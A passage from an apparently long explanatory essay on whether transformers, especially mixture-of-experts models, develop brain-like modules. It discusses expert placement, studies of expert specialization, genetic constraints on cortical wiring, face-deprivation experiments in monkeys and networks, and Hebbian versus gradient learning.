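6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

At 450 gigabytes per second, the network can keep up with a chip that performs about 2,800 trillion operations per second, but at 50 gigabytes per second it can keep up with only about 300 trillion. Distance can still slow the system over the slower links, but a longer route doesn't add to the total time if communication still finishes before computation. A brain can't eliminate the effect of distance this way, because a long axon takes up space even when its delay does no harm.

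Kimi K3 reduces the amount of data to send by shrinking each token's list from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the routed experts work on it. In the launch post for *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI still recommends running the model on at least 64 chips with fast links between them. The need to move data between chips clearly influences how developers design frontier models, but much of the engineering aims to keep it from restricting which experts a token can use.

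### Moving experts after training

Some methods reduce communication only after training, so they don't affect what the model learns. In *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) record which experts a trained model tends to use together and put them on the same chip. If experts 1 and 3 are always used together, as are 2 and 4, then placing 1 and 2 on one chip and 3 and 4 on another sends every token to both chips. Swapping experts 2 and 3 sends each token to only one chip.

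For real models, Shi and colleagues look for the placement with the lowest value of

C = Σ pᵢⱼ · dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the number of times the model selects experts i and j together, divided by the number of times it selects at least one of them. The distance dᵢⱼ is 0 if they are on the same chip, 1 if they are on different chips in one server, and a larger number if they are in different servers. Popular experts are often selected together, so the best placement for communication can overload a few chips. A further step therefore swaps experts between busy and less busy chips. The full system, which can also skip some less important experts, processed 1.23 to 1.86 times as many tokens per second as two existing methods.

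Placing experts on different chips doesn't by itself change the model's output. It is the same kind of rearrangement as reordering the neurons in a layer, on a larger scale. A map of the chips afterwards would show experts with related uses close together, much as in the cortex, but each expert would be as specialized as before. Spatial clustering in a data centre is therefore not evidence that distance affected what the model learned.

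### What experts specialize in

Researchers have disagreed about whether experts handle broad subjects, such as biology, or particular words and punctuation marks. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) conclude in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neither description is right, because experts typically perform one narrow task within one subject area, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics.

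They reached this conclusion by having a language model describe hundreds of experts from passages where each expert was highly active. A second language model then tested the descriptions on new text. They also estimated how much the experts contributed directly to the model's predictions, and found strong support for the descriptions. This is good evidence about what the experts do, though removing them would show more directly which abilities depend on them.

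Herbst and colleagues also studied single neurons in 12 models. For each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the activity of one or a few neurons. A single neuron in an expert was often nearly enough, while ordinary models usually needed several. OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token, did better than an ordinary model from the same developers that uses all 7 billion. Single neurons also corresponded more closely to single concepts in models that use a smaller share of their experts, such as a Qwen3 model that uses about 6%, compared with 25% for Mixtral.

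This difference may come partly from the test. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router may already have removed many of the confusing cases. Still, the trend with sparser routing suggests that limiting computation makes neurons more specialized. However, specialization in narrow jobs does not divide a model into parts as broad as the brain's language system.

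### One pool of experts for each document

Wang and colleagues tested whether a different routing rule could produce broader divisions. Their model, EMO, averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a document. The experts with the highest averages form a pool, which can differ between documents, and the router selects experts for every token in the document from that pool. The model receives no topic labels, whereas the designers of some other models assign experts to particular brain networks. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with pools of any size.

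Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on 1 trillion tokens. Each model has 14 billion weights, uses 1 billion of them for each token, and routes each token to 8 of 128 experts in a layer. The researchers then identified the experts that each model used most for a subject, such as physics or history, and removed the rest.

| Experts kept | Points lost by EMO | Points lost by the standard model |
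|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 | about 10 |
| 12.5% | about 3 | about 15 |

These losses are large for the standard model, whose full version answered only 42.4% of questions correctly on the MMLU test, where guessing gives 25%. With EMO, a few example questions were enough to find a good set of experts. The full EMO model did slightly worse than the standard one on four of five groups of tests and slightly better on the fifth.

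Wang and colleagues also grouped tokens by the experts each model used to process them. The standard model's groups included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's included health, US politics, and reviews of films and books. Both models had the same limit on computation, so that limit alone didn't produce specialization by subject. The document rule produced it, with little loss of performance.

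Wang and colleagues show that a subject's experts can work without the others. For AI safety, researchers still need to test whether removing a dangerous subject's experts eliminates that ability while the remaining experts continue to work. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off experts for gambling or risky biomedical knowledge, but they leave this for future work.

EMO also showed that load balancing can conflict with specialization by subject. Suppose four experts each handle one subject, and a chip computes the balancing term from its own documents, which are all legal. The legal expert gets every token, so the term reaches its maximum of 4, and training pushes the router to spread legal text over all four experts. If the chips instead pool their statistics, and the four subjects are equally common in the whole batch, the term is only 1 for the same experts. Wang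 and colleagues found that training was unstable when they balanced experts over just a few documents at a time, and switched to pooled statistics.

DeepSeek-V4's training includes a very weak penalty on extreme imbalance in expert use within a single sequence of text, which slightly discourages sending a whole document to a few experts. In the model's first three expert layers, a fixed rule picks the experts from the token's identity alone, so the subject of the text doesn't affect the choice. Physical costs can thus push brains and AI systems in opposite directions, because a brain region saves energy by staying silent most of the time, while an expensive chip wastes money when it sits idle.

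### Specialized neurons in many experts

Designers choose how to divide a model into experts before training, and its specialized parts need not follow those divisions. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialized neurons regardless of which expert they belonged to. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, taking into account how much weight the router gave its expert. In each of six models, they selected the top-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each of nine kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code.

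Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of their top neurons, while different kinds shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%. Some of the models' neurons therefore matter more for some subjects than for others, but many top neurons serve several subjects. In an average set, only 28–40% of the neurons were unique to that kind of text. Silencing a subject's top neurons confirmed that the models rely on them. Task format also mattered, as multiple-choice questions and open-ended text on the same subject shared only about 35% of their top neurons.

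Neurons for the same subject were concentrated in some experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other subjects. On average, 13–23% of experts had significantly more than their share of the neurons exclusive to a given kind of text, and together they held 66–83% of those neurons. Routers also sent these experts more text of that kind. This helps explain why studies of whole experts have disagreed. An expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, for instance, is useful for mathematics, physics and computer science.

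Deleting the experts that receive the most medical text would leave some of a model's medical knowledge intact, because some of the relevant neurons are elsewhere, and it would probably weaken other abilities. Selecting individual neurons across experts would be more precise, but the neurons that medicine shares with other subjects would still be a problem.

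## Genes and development

Designers build the experts into a mixture-of-experts model before training starts. Brains also have much of their structure before any experience, and much of that structure comes from genes. This could seriously weaken the argument from brains to AI. If human genes reserve one patch of cortex for faces and another for language, people inherit those modules, and a transformer, which inherits nothing of the kind, may well have none. If genes only lay out the cortex in a general way, and experience determines what each part does, a transformer's lack of genes matters much less.

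### How much a genome can hold

In a very small nervous system, genes can specify every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and their wiring is largely the same in every member of an inbred strain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a table with one bit for each possible connection would take about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

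Human brains are far too large for such a table. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses (connections) each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in all. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full list would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds and so holds 2 bits, which gives a total of about 6 × 10⁹ bits. A list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too long to fit, even if the genome did nothing but wire the brain. Some animals have much larger genomes, and one lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human, but even that would be far too little. Zador suspects that a small genome is an advantage because it forces evolution to find general rules.

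A short rule can wire a network of any size. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid. Other rules depend on cell types. Genes give different neurons different surface molecules, which growing axons use to find their partners. Suppose a region has 1,000 neurons of 10 types, and a neuron's type alone determines which others it connects to. The genome then needs a table of 100 entries, one for each pairing of types, instead of a million.

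A rule that connects neurons by type gives many neurons the same wiring, but it may not make the network modular. The network splits into separate groups if every type connects only to itself. But if there are two types and each connects only to the other, no connection stays within a type, and the modularity score Q for a division by type is −0.5. A small genome is therefore not in itself a reason to expect modules, because modularity depends on which wiring rules evolved.

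### The layout at birth

Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, review these rules in the cortex. Before birth, the activity of genes such as *Emx2* and *Pax6* rises or falls gradually across the developing cortex, and these gradients determine where the visual, auditory and motor areas will be. Other gradients, including those of guidance molecules called ephrins, set up a map within each area. In a visual map, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. Waves of spontaneous activity in the retina then refine the visual map before the eyes have seen anything.

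Later visual areas seem to need few additional instructions. Starting with the first, each visual area sends its connections to the adjacent cortex in mirror image, so one repeated rule can produce a series of maps. Newborn macaques already have maps throughout the visual system, and the long-range connections between the maps also form before birth. Arcaro and Livingstone speculate that the same is true of hearing.

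These maps are a clear case of spatial clustering that comes from genes, but they arrange neurons by location in the visual scene, not by categories such as faces. They also have biases that could matter later. Neurons that cover the centre of the visual field respond to small areas, so they tend to respond more strongly to short, curved shapes, while those that cover the edges respond more strongly to long, straight ones. Faces have many curves, and monkeys and people usually look straight at them. In adults, the face domains (patches of cortex that respond selectively to faces) lie where the maps represent the centre of the visual field. Domains for scenes, which contain more straight lines, lie where the maps represent the edges.

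### Monkeys that never saw a face

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, tested whether this layout is enough to produce a face domain. They raised macaques from birth without letting them see any faces. Murugesu (2017), in *Are babies hard-wired to look at our faces?*, reports that there were three such monkeys and that their carers wore welder's masks. The monkeys could see the carers' hands and bodies, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind room dividers.

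After a year, scans showed no face domains in the monkeys, but they did have domains for hands, bodies and scenes, in the same places as other monkeys. They also preferred to look at hands, whereas ordinary monkeys prefer faces. When they later lived among visible faces, their face-selective regions never became as strong as normal.

Face domains take time to appear even in monkeys that see faces every day. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, scanned four infants repeatedly and found stable face domains only from about 200 days of age. At one month, the same places responded more to films of monkeys than to films of scenery. But they responded about as strongly when the researchers pixelated the faces, so they were probably responding to something simpler than a face. The domains then became selective mainly by responding less and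 less to things other than faces.

The cortex can also form domains for things too recent to have influenced its evolution. Srihasam, Vincent and Livingstone (2014), in *Novel domain formation reveals proto-architecture in inferotemporal cortex*, trained young monkeys on several sets of unfamiliar images, including human symbols. The monkeys developed a separate region for each set, in a similar place in every monkey, even though they had learned the sets in different orders. People who can read have a region for text, in a consistent place, that people who cannot read lack. Children who played a great deal of Pokémon developed regions selective for the game's characters.

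Arcaro and Livingstone conclude that inherited maps determine where domains form, while their functions come from experience. The evidence is strong for the part of the visual system that recognizes objects. They propose that the same holds for the whole cortex, but no one has done an equivalent of the experiment with masks for language or reasoning about other minds, and doing one in humans would be unethical.

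### The case for innate specialization

In *Face detection mechanisms*, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) argue that animals are born able to detect faces. Minutes after birth, human babies prefer to look at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face have a similar preference. Kobylkov and Vallortigara also found neurons in such chicks that responded strongly to the face-like pattern and much less to the same pattern upside down.

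Evidence also comes from humans. The brains of babies one to four days old produce an electrical response to face-like patterns that seems to come partly from the cortex, and scans of babies aged two to nine months show several face-selective regions. In people blind from birth, parts of the temporal lobe respond selectively to categories, including faces, perceived through other senses.

These findings fit an inborn face domain, but each has another plausible explanation. The newborns' preference may depend on structures beneath the cortex, as Kobylkov and Vallortigara accept, and detecting three blobs is much simpler than recognizing a face. Two-month-old babies have already seen many faces. Arcaro and Livingstone add that some of the infant studies used films, in which movement and simple shapes could have caused the difference. Blind people can learn about faces by touch, so their responses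 are evidence that vision is unnecessary, but not that experience of faces is unnecessary.

The deprivation experiment is also open to objections. A year without faces might have destroyed an inborn domain instead of preventing one from forming, and Arcaro, Schade and colleagues write that experience is necessary for the "formation (or maintenance)" of face domains. Scans can miss face-selective neurons that are few or scattered. Other researchers have recorded face-selective neurons in macaques less than six weeks old, months before scans can detect a domain. Studies of deprived monkeys don't all agree, and Zador cites work in which monkeys raised without faces did prefer them at first sight. Kobylkov and Vallortigara also ask why the centre of the visual field would favour face-like shapes if evolution had not selected for it.

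It seems likely that animals inherit a crude attraction to faces but need a lot of practice to develop a full face domain. This attraction would work largely by making infants look at faces more often, which gives them more training on faces. Developers have a similar influence on a language model when they choose its training data. If this is the main contribution of genes, a transformer can have an equivalent.

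### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Artificial networks can help to separate the effects of a small genome from those of everything else in development. Shuvaev and colleagues trained one network to do a task and a second, much smaller network to act as its genome. Every neuron in the large network has a label, a short string of binary digits. The genome network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. The goal is to minimize

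J = E₀ + γH

where E₀ is the large network's error before it has had any training of its own, H is the size of the genome and γ sets the balance between them. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues chose a size and then repeated three steps, 500 times for the simplest task:

1. Train the large network briefly on the task.
2. Train the genome network to predict the resulting weights from the labels.
3. Replace all the large network's weights with these predictions.

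Evolution does not work this way, as they acknowledge, because what an animal learns during its life is not encoded in its genes. But the result is similar, a short description that produces a network with inborn abilities.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy "at birth" | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
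| Small photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on either task. The genome gave the networks for photographs a head start, but they then learned at the normal rate.

Some of what the genome retained was useful for other tasks. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer from a task with photographs to reading house numbers, the network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data using the compressed version of that layer, compared with 4.8 using a direct copy. Transferring the last two layers slowed learning, and a genome for handwritten digits didn't help with pictures of clothing. General image features seem useful to inherit, but the later, more specialized parts can be a handicap when the task changes, which is roughly what Arcaro and Livingstone's account would predict.

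Shuvaev and colleagues did not test whether compression makes a network modular. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, did measure modularity in a related model, where the weights are

W = X · O · Xᵀ

The matrix X lists how active each gene is in each neuron, and the matrix O lists how strongly each pair of genes promotes or prevents a connection. In the spatial version of the model, the neurons lie on a grid, and each gene's activity peaks at one point and fades with distance. Training moves these points and changes how far each gene's activity extends. A single-layer network recognized more than 80% of handwritten digits with fewer than 2% as many trainable parameters as an ordinary single-layer network, a limit that allows at most nine genes.

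In ordinary networks, modularity tends to rise early in training and fall towards the end. In the spatial version it did not change significantly, so the network improved at its task by adjusting its wiring rules while keeping much the same overall structure. This suggests that development can keep a network's structure stable. There is still no good evidence that a small genome causes different parts of a network to take on different functions.

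### Sharp modules from smooth gradients

Genes might also produce modules without specifying any of them. Grid cells are the clearest example. The spacing between the locations where a grid cell fires differs from cell to cell, in steps rather than smoothly. *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* describes at least four separate modules, each with its own spacing, along one axis of the brain region that contains these cells. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (Kang and Balasubramanian, 2019) reports that the spacing grows on average by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 from one module to the next.

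One possible explanation is that a gene switches on or off at each boundary. In 2025, Khona, Chandra and Fiete proposed an alternative called peak selection, which requires only a cell property that changes gradually along the axis and competition between nearby neurons. *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, from MIT News, summarizes the proposal.

Competition between neighbouring cells makes activity settle into a repeating pattern. In the model, one interaction is the same everywhere and favours a few spacings. Another changes gradually along the axis, and the spacing it favours grows with it. In a simplified example, suppose the first interaction favours spacings of 30, 42 and 59 centimetres, while the spacing favoured by the second rises steadily from 30 to 59. If each patch of cortex settles on whichever of the three spacings is closest to the one favoured by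 the second interaction, every patch where that value is below 36 centimetres ends up at 30. Just past that point the spacing jumps to 42, even though the properties of the cells change only gradually.

The number of modules in the model stays the same when the sheet of neurons grows, so the same rules could work in both a mouse and a human. The model also predicts that no gene or cell property changes abruptly where the grid spacing changes abruptly. Chandra reports that it fits existing recordings better than earlier models, but researchers have not yet established that real grid cells form this way. Kang and Balasubramanian had already obtained discrete modules from a smooth gradient by a somewhat different mechanism, which makes the general idea more credible.

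Peak selection makes it more plausible that brains have modules without genes for each one. It gives less reason to expect modules in transformers, because it depends on position. The neurons in a transformer layer do not act on one another directly, and no property changes gradually from the first neuron in the list to the last. A topographic loss would give the neurons positions, but it would not make neighbours compete while the model runs. The modules that peak selection produces are also quite narrow, since they all do the same job at different scales.

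### What a transformer starts with

A transformer starts with an architecture and random weights. The architecture imposes some divisions, such as the one between attention and feed-forward steps, but the design is usually much the same from layer to layer, and no part is set aside for grammar or arithmetic. The cortex may also be more uniform than it looks. Zador notes that the visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, and that neuroscientists have long suspected that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit. But signals from the eyes and ears enter the cortex at different places, while all the words in a text enter a language model by the same route.

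The random weights contain even less of a plan. Developers choose their typical size so that training goes smoothly, and make them random so that neurons differ, since two neurons with identical weights would normally receive identical updates and stay identical. Well-chosen sizes help a network learn but do not specify each neuron's role. In one control experiment, Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights that a genome network had produced, which preserved their sizes but destroyed their arrangement. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell to chance, although the network still learned markedly faster than usual.

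Training in stages is a closer parallel to inheritance, because each stage starts from the abilities that the previous one produced. But a later stage normally receives all of the earlier weights, whereas an animal inherits only what fits in a genome. Zador argues that training an artificial network corresponds to evolution and individual learning combined. On this view, transformers lack the genome's limit on how much information can be inherited, but training can still produce whatever useful structure evolution produced.

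Depth is the only dimension along which every transformer has a fixed order. Herbst and colleagues compared experts across several mixture-of-experts models and found that their roles were loosely ordered by depth. Early experts joined pieces of words, such as the parts of rare chemical names. Experts in the middle layers handled syntax, deeper ones handled knowledge of particular subjects, and late ones handled formatting. This ordering is only suggestive because it comes from selected examples.

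Separately trained models share no genes and start from different random weights. If they still develop similar divisions of labour in similar layers, that similarity does not require a detailed inherited plan. It could come from the architecture, in which words enter at one end and predictions leave at the other, or from training on similar text. Similarities between people's brains could likewise come from inherited structure or from shared experience, since nearly everyone grows up around faces and speech. Because of permutation symmetry within a layer, there is no reason for a given specialist to have the same number in two models.

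### A network that never saw a face

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, repeated the mask experiment on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They removed from its training data every image in which they found a face, including the faces of other primates and cartoon characters, which left about 660,000 images. They then looked for channels that responded selectively to faces. A channel is a group of units that detect the same pattern at different places in an image.

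The face-deprived network had two face-selective channels, compared with four in an ordinary AlexNet. Five more networks trained in the same way each had one or two. The deprived network's channels were much less selective, responding 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next-best category, against 3.63 times in the ordinary network. Unlike the ordinary network's channels, they did not respond more to upright faces than to inverted ones. After a little extra training on faces, the deprived network could distinguish faces from objects with 86.5% accuracy, against 93.9% for the ordinary network. It was slightly better at telling individuals apart, at 69.3% against 65.9%.

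Xu and colleagues conclude that a face module can emerge without genes for faces or any experience of them, but the evidence for a module is rather thin. They found two weakly face-selective channels out of 256. With 205 categories, one or two channels would be expected to respond most strongly to faces by chance. Their test was stricter, requiring a reliably higher response to faces than to the runner-up category, but the two channels may still only be a by-product of having many general features. They also didn't silence the channels to see whether face recognition got worse.

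The monkeys and the network are more alike than they first appear. Xu and colleagues mention that the monkeys raised without faces had weak and variable responses to faces in the usual places, but these did not meet the standard for a domain. In both the monkeys and the network, general visual experience seems to produce a slight preference for faces, and seeing faces makes it much stronger. The network had no inherited information about faces, so at least this pattern does not require any.

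### A scaffold supplied by designers

Designers can also specify what genes leave unspecified. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) made four copies of every layer in small trained language models with about a billion weights. They assigned one copy to each of four human brain networks, which handle language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. In each layer, a router sends every token to one of the four copies.

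The specialization came from a short first stage of training. The researchers collected 3,055 worked answers to reasoning problems and had GPT-4o label each sentence with one of the four functions. Each copy was trained only on the sentences labeled with its function. They then trained the router on the same data, and finally the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without labels. The first two stages used about 0.3% as many examples as the last, yet the specialization largely survived. Feedback between the router and the experts probably helped preserve it, and the training had no load-balancing term to work against it.

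Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores in mathematics, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. A later version of the work, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), reports the same for a model with 3 billion weights. The experts' roles were less distinct in other areas, as removing the world expert also lowered scores on some social reasoning tasks. Removing the language expert usually reduced performance on everything to chance. In the human brain, by contrast, damage to the language system can leave reasoning largely intact.

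AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues also ran tests on the finished models that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. The test for language mostly picked out units in the language expert, and the test for hard problems picked out the logic expert. The test for reasoning about other minds did not pick out the social expert, perhaps because it had only 10 pairs of examples.

The best evidence that the labels mattered is a comparison with models whose sentences went to random experts in the first stage. On a set of reasoning tests, the models with meaningful labels averaged 38.7% and 36.3%, depending on the starting model, while those with random assignment averaged 37.6% and 33.6%. Ordinary models without experts scored 37.7% and 35.8%, so specialization did not lower the average score.

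A small scaffold can therefore have a lasting effect on a transformer, but here the designers chose the functions, made a separate expert for each and labelled the first examples. EMO developed experts for different subjects without labels, but its designers added a routing rule to produce them. Without either kind of scaffold, experts may be much less separate than they look. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) removed experts from Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights, and concluded that the model's apparent modularity "mostly dissolves".

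## Local learning rules

Experience alters a brain's inherited layout largely by strengthening and weakening individual synapses. A synapse can respond to the activity of the two neurons it joins. It can also receive chemicals such as dopamine, but the brain releases these to large groups of neurons at once. A synapse has no obvious access to information about how neurons further along use the signal it passes on.

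In a transformer, backpropagation supplies that information. It works backwards through the layers from the error at the output, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. If brains have modules because their synapses learn from so little information, transformers lack that cause of modularity. Whittington and Dorrell guess that plasticity rules matter little, and if they are right, this difference is unimportant.

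### Two updates for one weight

Suppose a connection of weight w runs from an input neuron with activity x to a hidden neuron with activity h. The hidden neuron connects to each output k with weight vₖ. That output has activity ŷₖ and should have activity yₖ. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, compare several learning rules in small linear networks of this kind. The simplest Hebbian update, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, is

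Δw = η · x · h

and the gradient update is

Δw = η · x · Σₖ vₖ(yₖ − ŷₖ)

where η is the step size. The Hebbian update uses only the activity of the two neurons. The gradient update also uses the error at every output and the weights of connections elsewhere in the network.

Gradient descent and the Hebbian update can change a connection in opposite directions. Let x = 1 and h = 2, and let the hidden neuron connect to two outputs with weights of 3 and −1. If the outputs are too low by 0.1 and 0.5, the weighted sum of these errors is 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.2, so gradient descent weakens the connection. The Hebbian update strengthens it regardless of the task. Repeated Hebbian updates also make weights grow without limit, so practical versions include a way to limit them.

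### Do brains approximate gradients?

Learning from a signal that is the same for every neuron is inefficient, because the signal doesn't distinguish the neurons that caused a mistake from those that didn't. Many theorists therefore suspect that brains somehow approximate gradients, and several have worked out how local signals could do this.

One proposal, contrastive Hebbian learning, compares two states of the network. In one, the outputs are free. In the other, something holds them at their correct values. Feedback connections return a fraction γ of the output activity to the hidden neurons, so the hidden neuron's activity changes between the two states by

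h_correct − h_free = γ · Σₖ vₖ(yₖ − ŷₖ)

Dividing the change in a hidden neuron's activity by γ gives the sum in the gradient update. In the example above, with γ = 0.1, the activity falls by 0.02, and 0.02/0.1 recovers the 0.2. The update to a synapse therefore depends only on the activity of its own two neurons at two different times. However, the feedback connections must have the same strengths as the forward ones, and it is unclear how a brain would keep them equal.

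Other theories rely on dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. In the model from *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, each neuron's dendrites compute an error as the difference between excitation from higher areas and inhibition from nearby cells. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) proposes that similar feedback controls learning across a series of cortical areas.

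Some experimental evidence now supports neuron-specific teaching signals. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) linked two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to a display. The mouse earned a reward by raising the activity of one group and lowering that of the other. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals* reports that the mice learned this within a week, that the two groups' dendrites received opposite signals during learning, and that mice failed to learn when the team suppressed those signals. Because the groups were intermingled, a chemical broadcast to the whole area could hardly have produced these opposite signals.

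This is not enough to show that brains run gradient descent. The experiment covered a handful of neurons whose effect on the reward was unusually direct, whereas backpropagation carries errors through many layers. Researchers also disagree about what such dendritic signals contain. *Modeling unsigned temporal difference errors in apical dendrites of L5 neurons* (2025) argues that they may indicate when something important is happening without telling each neuron which way to change. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* points out that brains may also have learning methods that nobody in machine learning has thought of, since the dendrites of a single neuron can act like a small network.

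Observing Hebbian changes in a brain would not settle the matter either. *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (2025) shows that gradient descent with weight decay can itself come to look Hebbian. A linear layer is enough to see why. Near the end of training, the weights W hardly change, so the average push from the task must cancel the shrinkage from weight decay, which makes it equal to λW. The Hebbian update for an input x is the product of x with the layer's activity h = Wx. The overlap between the two, averaged over inputs, is

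λ · ⟨|h|²⟩

This is positive whenever the layer is active, and for a given level of activity it grows with the strength of the decay. An experimenter who recorded only the weight changes driven by the task would therefore see connections tend to strengthen between neurons that fire together, even though the network was following a gradient.

If brains do approximate gradients, their learning differs less from a transformer's than it seems, which removes one weakness in the case for predicting AI modules from brain modules. If they don't, the next question is whether local rules produce modules that gradients would not.

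### How local rules could create modules

Local learning rules might produce modules. Under a Hebbian rule, neurons that fire together strengthen their connections, which makes them more likely to fire together again. Inhibition can then separate one such group from another. Transformers, by contrast, are trained by gradient descent, which strengthens a connection only when doing so lowers the loss. The closest parallel is probably the feedback between the router and the experts in a mixture-of-experts transformer, which load balancing counteracts.

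Bergoin, Torcini and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and maintenance of modularity in neural networks*, simulated this process with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory spiking neurons. Every neuron began with weak, random connections to all the others. A current then stimulated one half of the network or the other, in random order, 35 times for 0.8 seconds each. Each connection changed according to the timing of its two neurons' spikes. Excitatory connections followed a Hebbian rule, which strengthened them when the two neurons fired at nearly the same time. Inhibitory connections followed either the same rule or its reverse, called anti-Hebbian, which strengthens inhibition between neurons that do *not* fire together.

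| Rule for inhibitory neurons | Wiring after training | Activity after training |
|---|---|---|
| All anti-Hebbian | Each group inhibits the other | One group stays active and silences the other |
| All Hebbian | The groups are disconnected | Both groups fire slowly and independently |
| Half of each | Each group restrains itself and inhibits the other | Both fire slowly, and a burst in one briefly silences the other |

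All three networks became modular in different ways, but only the mixture gave realistic activity without splitting the network in two. Its modules also lasted, because although the connections kept changing after training, spontaneous bursts reactivated one group at a time and strengthened the links inside it. A larger network of 1,000 neurons kept ten modules intact for four simulated hours. When Bergoin and colleagues scrambled the inhibitory connections of a trained network, the bursts rebuilt the modules. When they scrambled the excitatory connections instead, the modules partly recovered within an hour but had disappeared by the twelfth hour.

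The experimenters, however, chose which neurons to stimulate together, so they had already divided the network's activity in two, and the local rules reproduced that division in the connections. This could well happen in a brain, which receives separate inputs from different senses, but it doesn't explain how a network would divide up mixed inputs such as text. When the stimuli overlapped, some neurons became hubs with mixed selectivity. Neurons within a transformer's feed-forward layer also don't connect to one another, so they could not form groups in this way under any learning rule.

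### Different rules on the same task

A fairer test gives several learning rules the same mixed inputs. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) does this with linear networks. A typical task has eight objects, one for each combination of size, shape and colour. The network receives these three features and a separate input that identifies the object. It must produce some outputs that depend only on the features, such as whether to turn left or right, and others that are unique to each object. Ideally, one part of the network would compute the turns from the features alone, since that would also work for unfamiliar objects.

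Networks trained by gradient descent do not separate the two parts. The object's identity also predicts the correct turn, so the network uses both sources. Suppose the features supply a share a of the signal for a turn and the identities supply the rest. This takes one weight of size a from the relevant feature and eight weights of size 1 − a, one from each identity. Gradient descent from small initial weights favours the solution with the smallest squared weights,

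a² + 8(1 − a)²

which is lowest when a = 8/9. The identities therefore supply a ninth of the signal, although the network could have ignored them.

Jarvis and colleagues then tried Hebbian, anti-Hebbian and contrastive Hebbian rules, and a version of predictive coding, in which feedback cancels activity that higher layers already predict. The networks learned at different speeds, but they all learned the same modes as under gradient descent, where a mode is a pattern of inputs and outputs that the network learns as a unit. One mode linked both kinds of input to both kinds of output, so none of the rules separated the two kinds. They were separated only when the network was built by hand with two fully separate pathways.

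This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that local learning creates divisions by itself. A purely Hebbian rule cannot learn such a task, so the "Hebbian" and anti-Hebbian networks both used error correction as well. It is not very surprising that rules that all correct errors reach the same overall solution in a linear network. Jarvis and colleagues also compared what the whole network computes rather than what each hidden neuron does, and many internal arrangements can produce the same computation.

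Cao and colleagues examined the hidden activity of such networks and found that it differed between learning rules, even though many of the rules led to perfect answers. Their networks had 32 hidden neurons and learned 15 properties of eight plants and animals. With inhibitory feedback, the hidden activity mainly distinguished broad categories such as plants and animals, while positive feedback gave more weight to finer distinctions, such as between oak and pine. With a strong Hebbian term, the hidden activity no longer reflected the hierarchy of categories.

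The learning rule can thus change how a network represents things without changing its answers. But Cao and colleagues measured how similar the hidden activity was for each pair of objects, and this similarity stays the same when the activity space is rotated. Their results therefore don't show whether any of the rules made individual neurons more specialized.

### When an advantage of modules disappears

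Small changes to a learning algorithm can determine whether modules are useful. In 1989, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn trained networks to report what pattern appeared on a small grid and where it was. Networks with separate hidden neurons for the two tasks learned better than networks that shared them, because updates for one task disrupted the other. This interference looked like a good explanation for why the brain has separate "what" and "where" routes.

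Bullinaria, in *The Importance of Neurophysiological Constraints for Modelling the Emergence of Modularity*, explains that the advantage depended on the measure of error. For a weight from a hidden neuron with activity h to an output o that should equal t, the update in Bullinaria's simulations is

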